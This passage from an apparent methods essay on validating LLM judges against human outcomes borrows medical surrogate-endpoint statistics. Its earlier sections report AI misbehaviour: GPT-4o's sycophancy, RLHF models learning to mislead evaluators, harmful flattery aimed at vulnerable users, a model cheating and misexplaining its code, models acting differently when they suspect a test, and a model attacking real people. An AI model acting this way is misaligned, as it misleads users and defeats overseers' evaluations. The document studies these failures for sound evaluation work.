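So far, human judgment has been the standard for checking everything else. But a person's approval of an answer is not the same as a benefit to that person, and there is a well-documented case in which the two did not match.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

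Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

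Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it launched the model based on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that in future it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results were good.

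The episode is weak evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal alone. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The episode is much stronger evidence about the choice of endpoint. OpenAI ran an A/B test of the finished model with real users, which is about as direct as a measurement of approval can be, and the result favoured a model that the company withdrew within days. A judge-swap study with blind votes as its true endpoint might well have favoured the same model.

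Besides flattering people, a model can win undeserved approval by giving convincing wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, and compared their verdicts with known answers. The models answered questions about a long passage or wrote programs. After RLHF, they were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 on the programming task. This happened under ordinary reward training, without any attempt to train the models to deceive. People might have caught more of the errors with more time, but developers who pay people to judge outputs rarely give them much.

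The models in that study are old now, but the difficulty remains. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so plausible that the grader at first looked faulty. On closer reading, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly but materially from those in the model's code. This is one tester's tentative account of a few days' work, but it shows how a study that took a human's quick, mistaken verdict as the truth would have counted the grader's correct verdicts as disagreements.

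The study by Eshuijs and colleagues shows what happens when training aims directly at approval. In one of their examples, a 23-year-old who hopes to work as a fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and gets the answer "you'd be a fool not to try". A stressed new parent who asks more cautiously about smoking gets a suggestion to see a healthcare provider. Both answers suit the person who asked, so the average approval rating would look fine even though only the parent got decent advice.

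Approval can still be useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the therapy setting, the larger models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained earned high approval with far less harmful advice than the smaller ones, so models could earn approval honestly even from users with a weakness to exploit. Approval seems to be a reasonable surrogate where people can see whether an answer is good and where what they like now is also good for them later. Outside those conditions it needs validating like any other surrogate, against correct answers or against what later happened to the user.

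### Policies that suspect a test

Behavioural tests avoid the weakness of votes, but they assume that a language model acts the same way in a test as it does outside one. The model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. Medicine mostly doesn't need this assumption, because a patient's arteries behave the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest findings in December 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-launch test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

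A model can think it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring behaviour. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how far a belief in being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

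Experiments that change what the model believes give a more useful answer, though their results so far are mixed. peralice added a line at the top of a task in which models tend to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and in 7 per cent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. A test that Fable 5.2 recognises would therefore make it look much more honest than it is.

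Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the evaluation's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its performance substantially, upwards if the stated objective was correct and downwards if it was false.

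The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test and also described it as measuring behaviour, which is a fair hint at the objective. If they are compatible, what a model infers about the testers' aims matters more than whether it detects a test.

A bias that affects every policy equally would mostly cancel out when a developer compares judges. But the comparison could be distorted if one judge trains its policy to be more alert to tests than another judge does. A judge that rewards guessing what the grader wants could plausibly do this. The evaluator's errors would then differ between policies, as in Schultzberg's example, except that here the policy's behaviour causes the difference and human relabelling will not reveal it. A developer can check for this by adding a line like peralice's to a random half of the test runs for every policy. If the line changes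 the policies' behaviour by different amounts, the comparison depends on whether they respond as if they are being tested.

Reading the policies' written reasoning for signs of suspicion is a weaker check, and it is getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are eroding. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are eroding faster than the institute had expected.

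Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour, even if the model believed that nothing was real. During one of AISI's cyber-security evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model says about simulations.

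### Writing the outcome down first

With this many candidates, a team that looks at the results before choosing an outcome will usually find one that agreement appears to predict. If agreement predicts nothing and the team tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A clinical trial fixes its main endpoint in a protocol before the results come in. A judge-swap experiment can do the same with a one-page protocol that is written before anyone trains the first policy and specifies three things.

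The page should name one behaviour as the main outcome, the rule for scoring it, and the person or model that applies the rule. If a model does the scoring, it should not be a candidate judge or a close relative of one, and the page should give the number of answers from each policy that people will label to check the model's scores. Other outcomes can go on a secondary list. It is sensible to include one that could show whether a gain on the main outcome came with a loss elsewhere, such as a sycophancy test when the main outcome is human votes.

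**The population of prompts.** A policy can treat most users well and exploit a few. Williams and colleagues, whose work Eshuijs and colleagues build on, found that models learn to target gameable users selectively even when there are few of them. If 2 per cent of prompts come from such users and the policy gives harmful advice on half of those prompts, the overall rate of harmful advice is 1 per cent, which is easy to overlook. The page should therefore specify the source of the prompts and a sample of the vulnerable group large enough to report separately.

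The outcome needs a time horizon, both for how long the policy trains and for how long people use it. In the therapy setting, exploitation by the four-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model did not increase during the first half of its 300 training steps, then rose sharply, past the level of the two smallest models in the family. A comparison at step 150 would have missed this rise. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, and votes on single answers can't measure that change.

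A complete entry might define the outcome as the share of conversations in which the policy endorses a harmful plan, scored by two people who don't know which judge trained the policy. The conversations would start from 2,000 opening messages sampled from last month's real use, a quarter of them from users who make clear what they hope to hear. Each conversation would run for ten turns and use the policy from the end of training. If the team later decides that another outcome would have been better, it can write a new page and test that outcome on new judge swaps.

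## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

Once a team has chosen the outcome, it has to measure the surrogate, judge-human agreement. Several measures of agreement can be computed from the same verdicts, and a judge can score very well on one and poorly on another. People also disagree among themselves, which limits how well any judge can score against their labels.

### The measures in use

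The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the judge ranks the same way people do. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent.

Other measures suit verdicts such as pass and fail. Suppose people and a judge grade the same 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| People fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

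The judge agrees with people on 86 + 4 answers, so raw agreement is 90 per cent. But a judge that passed everything unread would also get 90 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. In the example, pₑ = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836, so κ = 0.064 / 0.164 = 0.39. The judge that passes everything has a κ of zero.

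Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. This judge passes 86 of the 90 good answers, a sensitivity of 96 per cent, but fails only 4 of the 10 bad ones, a specificity of 40 per cent. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, because plain accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the test set. In Schultzberg's formula, the difference a judge measures is the real difference multiplied by J. This judge's J is 0.36, so a real improvement of ten points would show up as 3.6 points.

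Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels. On a rating scale, α can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With two raters and simple categories it comes out close to κ, and in the example it is also 0.39.

Rank correlation compares whole models instead of single answers. If dᵢ is the difference between the judge's and the humans' rank for model i, and there are n models, Spearman's coefficient is

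ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

A judge that swaps the top two of five models but otherwise matches the human ranking gets a Spearman rank correlation of 0.9. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found in *Judging the Judges* that a judge can rank models well while often being wrong about single answers. They had nine models answer trivia questions. One judge was a simple program that checked whether the response contained the reference answer. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.64, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, because its errors affected all the models in much the same way.

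Under GRPO, the policy learns from differences between one model's answers to the same prompt, so training needs a judge that orders those answers correctly. A judge could misorder many of them and still rank nine different models correctly.

### High agreement with low kappa

The gap between raw agreement and κ is common. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, graded the same answers on two datasets. They agreed on 90.8 per cent of answers in the first dataset and 83.7 per cent in the second, but κ was lower on the first, at 0.453 against 0.491. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83 per cent on the first dataset and 68 per cent on the second.

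*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. Raw agreement was between 79 and 85 per cent, but κ was only between 0.38 and 0.51. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because the possible verdicts are A, B and tie. That cannot be the whole explanation, because raw agreement of 85 per cent and chance agreement of one third would give a κ of 0.78.

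Ties probably account for most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them. If so, a κ of 0.48 means that judge and humans agreed on about 65 per cent of all pairs, well below the raw 85 per cent.

People also often disagree about whether two answers are tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63 per cent of the disagreements between two people, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one answer. When neither called a tie, they agreed fairly well, with an average κ of 0.68.

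Kappa (κ) can also be misleading. It is zero even for a judge that is right 95 per cent of the time if the better answer comes first in every pair, because the human label is then always "A" and chance agreement equals observed agreement. Norman and colleagues warn that this happens on RewardBench, another popular test set, if the software keeps the answers in a fixed order. They randomised the order, as RewardBench's official script does, and obtained κ values between 0.62 and 0.90.

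Thakur and colleagues object that κ doesn't fully penalize a judge for leniency, because it computes chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate. They prefer Scott's π, which uses the average of the two rates. If people pass 50 of 100 answers and the judge passes those 50 plus 30 that people fail, κ is 0.40 and π is 0.34. The difference is small, and publishing the table of counts lets readers compute either.

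### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Even a perfect judge will disagree with labels that are wrong. Suppose each pair has one right answer, the human label is right with probability h, the judge is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed agreement = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h).

At h = 0.8, a perfect judge agrees with the human labels 80 per cent of the time, and a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with them 74 per cent of the time. The ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a six-point difference in agreement because the formula multiplies differences in accuracy by 2h − 1, which is 0.6 here.

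*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6, provides some evidence of this shrinkage. A person regraded the answers on which either judge had disagreed with the original labels, without seeing those labels. Regrading raised GPT-6's accuracy relative to JEV's by 1.7 points in one comparison and 3.3 in another, so errors in the labels seem to have hidden part of GPT-6's lead.

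A team can estimate h from how often two people agree. If each is right with probability h and their errors are independent, they agree at a rate of h² + (1 − h)², which is 68 per cent at h = 0.8. A perfect judge would agree with either of them 80 per cent of the time, so human-human agreement is a useful baseline for judge-human agreement but not strictly a ceiling.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people agreed on 88.9 per cent of verdicts about whether an answer broke a rule, and the judge agreed with people on 86.7 per cent. Under the assumptions above, h is about 0.94 and the judge is right about 92 per cent of the time. But the 88.9 per cent figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than six points.

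The human-human baseline can also be very low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models give up a correct position under pressure. On 30 shared items, two people had a κ of 0.395 with each other and 0.405 to 0.469 with the judge. These figures don't show that the judge is as good as a person, because it is hard to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one with labels this unreliable.

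On trivia questions, by contrast, Thakur and colleagues' human graders matched their own majority verdict 98.5 per cent of the time. Even the best judge scored eight points below them on Scott's π (multiplied by 100), and label noise explains little of this gap.

More human labels per answer raise the ceiling on judge-human agreement. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time.

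### When judge and labellers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes independent errors, but a judge trained on human preferences may well learn human mistakes. Let w be the probability that judge and labeller are both wrong about a pair. Then

observed agreement = a + h − 1 + 2w.

If labellers pick the worse answer in a fifth of pairs because it is longer, a judge that is always right agrees with them on only 80 per cent of pairs. A judge that makes the same errors as the labellers agrees with them on 100 per cent. One that is also right 80 per cent of the time, but makes unrelated errors, agrees on 68 per cent. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would therefore pick the one that shares the labellers' bias towards longer answers.

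Statistical correction for judge bias doesn't solve this if it uses the same labels. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model a judge's underlying score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature,

where the feature might be length. The coefficient γ measures how much more the judge values length than people do. If both overvalue it equally, γ is zero and the bias doesn't appear. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that removing a feature that both value could actually *lower* agreement.

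Adding judges may not help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a legal benchmark, four judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with Kendall's τ (another rank correlation) between 0.897 and 0.945 for every pair. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, but shared preferences could also explain it. To expose a shared bias, a team needs labels without that bias, such as known right answers or the verdicts of experts with time to check.

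### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Answers often have more than one reasonable label, although the discussion so far has assumed that only one is right. A sarcastic comment, for example, may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a careful rater may think both labels reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rating form allows only one label.

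Human raters and judge A might both accept either label for the sarcastic comment. If the form forces a choice, and the humans pick "not toxic" while judge A picks "toxic", this counts as disagreement. Judge B accepts only the harmless reading, picks "not toxic", and gets full marks. If the form had asked for every label that could reasonably apply, judge A would have matched the humans, but judge B would not. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone do not reveal which labels raters thought reasonable, unless the instructions cover such cases, for instance with a "maybe" option.

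One study tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked best and Mistral Small second worst under forced choice, but Mistral Small was best when the comparison used sets of reasonable labels. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30 per cent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral's.

The human ratings in this comparison are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers varied an assumption about how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They measured this for the judges, and it varied widely between judges and between tasks. The reversal can happen under plausible assumptions, but we don't know how often it happens with real raters.

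As a fairly easy remedy, Guerdan and colleagues advise writing instructions that settle the ambiguous cases or asking raters for all reasonable labels. If a team already has forced-choice ratings, it can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. If that isn't possible, they suggest comparing the judge's distribution of verdicts with the human distribution, so that a 6–4 split among people does not count as unanimous.

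### How many human labels a judge can save

A team can use a few human labels to correct for its judge's bias. The judge grades many answers, people grade a small sample of them, and the team computes the average of the human score minus the judge score in that sample and adds it to the judge's overall average. This removes the bias, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that it saves less work than one might hope.

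Let ρ now be the correlation between the judge's and the human verdicts on single answers from the model under evaluation. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. At ρ = 0.6 this is 1.56, so 1,000 human labels do the work of 1,560. Dorner and colleagues then consider a judge whose rate of agreement with the true verdicts is at least one half but no higher than the model's own success rate. In that case ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This holds however high the agreement is.

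On real benchmarks the saving was usually smaller. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge could save far more where judging is much easier than doing the task, because the limit doesn't apply there. But the theorem does cover a policy that overtakes its judge during training, so judges won't make human evaluation of trained policies cheap.

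The guarantees are even weaker without any correction. A judge that agrees with humans 85 per cent of the time can overrate or underrate a model by up to 15 points, so in the worst case it can reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart. The trivia results suggest that judges often do better than this in practice, but a developer can't tell from the agreement figure whether a particular judge does.

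### Strong judges have nearly the same scores

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured the accuracy of recent judges on three sets of answer pairs: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, and the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' PPE benchmark. The table gives the accuracy range for nine strong judges and includes a small four-billion-parameter model for comparison.

| Test set | Lowest of nine (%) | Highest of nine (%) | Spread (points) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (%) |
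|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.9 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 79.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking) | 4.0 | 72.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 90.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 93.4 (GPT-5, chat) | 3.3 | 85.3 |
| PPE | 62.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 69.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.1 | 60.4 |

The RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with those on the official leaderboard, because Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers into pairs and left out the questions about ties.

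On two of the three sets, all nine judges are within about four points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the worst of the nine on RewardBench 2 and the best on PPE, so their ranking depends on the test set. Measuring small gaps also requires a large test set. If two judges give different verdicts on 15 per cent of pairs, it takes about 5,800 pairs to reduce the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy to one point.

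The judges' agreement scores are so close together that a developer can't use them to predict whether judge A will train a better policy than judge B. Even the sign of the difference is uncertain. Yet Lai and colleagues found that two judges whose scores were within a point of each other on all three sets trained very different policies.

A harder test set can separate judges that score similarly on an easier one. In Norman and colleagues' study, the 21 judges scored within about six points of each other on MT-Bench but ranged from 65 to 96 per cent on JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had almost the same κ on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but their κ on JudgeBench rose with each generation (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

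The spread is wider on JudgeBench partly because it measures a different skill. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The ability to spot a wrong proof may matter little when a judge is used to train a policy that writes condolence letters. Experiments are needed to determine which test sets predict training results.

### What an agreement report should contain

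A report that gives only "90 per cent agreement with humans" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the figure. A useful report also includes the table of counts behind it and five other pieces of information.

- It says whose labels they are, how many people graded each answer, and how the team combined their verdicts. It also mentions any rater the team left out. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* discloses that it dropped one of six annotators for agreeing less with the others, a choice that raises human agreement.
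- It describes the answers: which models wrote them, how many were good, and in what order the judge saw each pair. Norman and colleagues recommend showing every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated a test, but it favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time.
- It explains whether raters could call a tie and how the calculation treats ties. If the team excluded them, it should give the figure with ties included as well.
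- It gives a confidence interval. Agreement of 90 per cent on 50 answers is compatible with anything from about 79 to 96 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also asks evaluators to state which sources of randomness the interval covers. Several pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the calculation should resample whole prompts.
- It reports human-human agreement on the same answers, using the same measure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this well. Its judge for the validity of proposed laws had a κ of 0.82 with the combined label of five experts, and pairs of experts had between 0.82 and 0.91 with each other.

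## Surrogate tests within a single experiment

Between 1989 and 2002, medical statisticians proposed three ways to test a surrogate with data from a single large trial, which records both the surrogate and the outcome for thousands of patients. The tests require a surrogate value for each patient, so they can't be used on judge-human agreement, which has no separate value for each answer. They can be used on the score that a judge gives to each of the trained policy's answers, and they help to explain how that score can rise while the answers get worse.

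### Prentice's criteria

A trial tests the null hypothesis that the treatments do not differ in their effect on the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, called a variable a "surrogate" only if testing for no difference between treatments on that variable is also a valid test of this hypothesis. This definition requires much more than a correlation between the variable and the true endpoint. It concerns only whether there is an effect, because Prentice thought a rule about the effect's size would be much harder to apply.

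Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate measured afterwards, and Y the true endpoint, equal to 1 if the patient has, say, a heart attack and 0 otherwise. Prentice stated the criteria for event rates over time. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a simpler version for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S)

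P(Y = 1 | S) ≠ P(Y = 1)

The first line is the stricter condition, requiring that patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk whichever treatment they received, so that the surrogate captures the whole effect of treatment. The second line requires only that the surrogate carry some information about risk.

To see why capture matters, write the risk in each treatment group as an average over surrogate values:

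P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

Under the first criterion, the first factor is the same for every treatment. A treatment can therefore change the risk, and so affect the true endpoint, only if it changes the distribution of the surrogate S.

Real surrogates rarely come close to this. Prentice considers a trial of breast cancer screening that counts diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women die at the same rate after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify, and pointed to a large prevention trial in which improvements in blood pressure,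 smoking and cholesterol did not produce the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease.

*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that under the capture criterion, an effect on the true endpoint implies an effect on the surrogate, but the converse, which users of surrogates want, does not follow. Suppose that patients with a low, medium or high surrogate reading have risks of 10, 5 and 10 per cent, whatever treatment they take. A drug that moves patients from high to low greatly changes the surrogate but leaves their risk the same, while a drug that moves them from medium to low doubles their risk. Prentice knew that the surrogate could change without the risk changing, and excluded this case with an extra assumption. This case cannot arise when the surrogate takes only two values, which is consistent with the remark by Molenberghs et al. (2002) that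 the criteria match Prentice's definition only for binary endpoints.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues turned the capture criterion into a calculation. An analyst first estimates the treatment effect τ from a model that contains only the treatment, then adds the surrogate to the model and estimates the effect again, as τ_adj. If the surrogate captures everything, τ_adj is zero. The proportion explained is

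PE = 1 − τ_adj / τ.

Freedman and colleagues' example is a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. After the first year, about 6.9 per cent of the men on the drug and 8.8 per cent of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The treatment effect was −0.261 in log odds and shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol at one year, so cholesterol explained 1 − 0.131/0.261, or 50 per cent, of the benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they admit is too wide to be useful.

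An upper limit of 591 per cent is a sign that PE is not really a proportion. If a treatment brings a benefit of 1.0 through the surrogate and a harm of 0.5 by another route, the total effect is 0.5 and the adjusted effect is −0.5, so PE = 2. If it brings a harm of 0.5 through the surrogate and a benefit of 1.0 by another route, PE = −1. When the total effect is close to zero, PE can take almost any value. PE also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In an example from the same paper, a surrogate explains 50 per cent of an effect in log odds and 73 per cent of it in excess odds.

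The calculation also needs a treatment effect that is large relative to its standard error. A trial whose effect is twice its standard error has at most a 39 per cent chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of the effect, even if the surrogate explains all of it. At four standard errors, the chance is between 64 and 92 per cent. The cholestyramine effect was 2.1 standard errors. With an effect that small, a non-significant τ_adj means only that the data are consistent with the criterion, which Freedman and colleagues call a weak form of validation.

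Noise in the surrogate causes the opposite error, making the surrogate appear to explain less of the treatment effect than it does. One cholesterol reading is a poor measure of a man's cholesterol over seven years, so adjusting for it leaves some of the treatment effect unexplained even if cholesterol is the entire mechanism. Adjusting for a judge's scores has the same problem if the judge would score the same answer differently a second time.

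### Principal stratification

Both methods compare patients who have the same surrogate value *after* treatment, and these patients may not be alike. A man with a cholesterol level of 250 on the drug might have had 300 without it, yet the analysis compares him with a man who has 250 on placebo. Randomisation made the two groups similar at the start, but sorting people by a later measurement can undo that. This is why Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022) say in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* that Prentice's criteria lack a causal interpretation.

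Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different grouping in 2002. Every patient has two potential surrogate values, S(0) under the control treatment and S(1) under the new one. The pair does not depend on which treatment the patient actually gets, so it can play the same role as age or sex, and comparing treatments among patients with the same pair is fair. The quantity of interest is the effect on the true endpoint within such a group, or *principal stratum*:

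E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = s₀, S(1) = s₁].

According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, if a surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it does not change, and some effect in patients whose surrogate it does. *Informed decision‐making* calls the first requirement causal necessity. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, express the idea as a surface that gives the treatment's effect on the outcome for every pair of surrogate values (s₀, s₁). For a good surrogate, the surface is zero where s₀ = s₁ and moves away from zero as they diverge.

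In medicine, each patient takes only one of the treatments, so nobody observes the same patient's results under both. Statisticians have to fill in the missing result with a model or an assumption. The comparison is much easier with language models, because a team can send the same prompt to two policies and see both results.

### Why agreement cannot take these tests

Suppose a team trains one policy with judge A, which agrees with people on 80 per cent of test pairs, and another with judge B, which agrees on 75 per cent. The treatment Z is the choice of judge, the unit is a single answer, and the outcome Y is whether that answer is good. If the surrogate S is the judge's agreement rate, S is 80 per cent for every answer from the policy trained with judge A and 75 per cent for every answer from the other policy.

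Judge-human agreement therefore describes the treatment, as a laboratory measurement of potency describes a batch of a drug. The potency is the same for every patient who takes that batch. Prentice's definition requires a surrogate to be a response variable, something that happens to a patient after treatment, so neither potency nor agreement qualifies.

Running the tests anyway gives uninformative results, however many answers are collected. The capture criterion holds automatically, because knowing that S is 80 already identifies the judge as A, so Z adds no information. The number of letters in the judge's name would pass for the same reason, provided the two names differ in length. The proportion explained cannot be estimated, because a regression cannot separate two variables that always change together. In principal stratification, every prompt has the pair (75, 80), so there are no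 prompts with equal values on which to check causal necessity.

Schultzberg notes a similar obstacle for software companies. An offline evaluation scores a model's outputs, while the online metric measures what users do, so the two cannot be observed on the same unit.

A team could get a measure that varies from answer to answer by recording whether the judge's verdict on each of the trained policy's answers matches a human's. This requires a human verdict on every answer. If human verdicts are the true endpoint, the team has then measured the outcome and no longer needs a surrogate.

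### Testing the judge's score

The judge's score on the trained policy's answers is a proper response variable because it has a value for each answer and training changes it. The obvious experiment compares the policy before training (Z = 0) with the policy after training (Z = 1), using the judge's score as S and a careful human rating as Y. Both policies answer the same prompts, the judge scores all the answers, and people rate them without knowing which policy wrote which.

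Prentice's criterion then requires that answers with the same judge score get the same average human rating, whichever policy wrote them. If people rate the old policy's answers 6.8 on average and the new policy's 5.9, among answers that the judge scored 7 out of 10, training has produced something that the judge overrates. The criterion is also easy to check on prompts where the judge's score did not change between policies, because the human rating should not have changed there either. Since a policy's answers to the same prompt vary, the team should draw several per prompt and compare averages.

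A score can be highly accurate on ordinary answers and still fail a surrogate test. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) study AI models that predict heart failure from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They want to use the change in the prediction as a surrogate for a treatment's effect. This works only if the way the treatment alters the patient's risk also shows up in the recording, which they describe as a much stronger condition than a close association between recordings and heart failure. Similarly, a judge must be able to see whatever training changes about the quality of an answer, and must value it correctly. A fabricated reference that looks real breaks this condition.

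Dean and colleagues consider the condition untestable without outcome data. They also assume that every recording made after treatment is of a kind that could have occurred in the model's training data, and this is easier to check. A developer can likewise compare the trained policy's answers with the answers on which people tested the judge. If many of the policy's answers are unlike any in that test, the agreement figure is weak evidence of how well the judge scores them.

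A team that only wants to measure how good one trained policy is can correct the judge's score with a small sample of human labels, so the score does not have to pass any of these tests. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) refines this kind of correction by using the labels to learn what outcome to expect for a given prediction. In large samples, its estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone, even when the predictions are poor. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so labels on the old policy's answers will not correct scores on the new policy's answers. A corrected estimate for one policy also does not predict how good a policy trained with the next judge will be.

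### The surrogate paradox

A score that fails these tests may merely overstate a real improvement or, worse, rise while quality falls, which is the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007), which named the paradox, showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy the earlier formal criteria, including those based on principal stratification.

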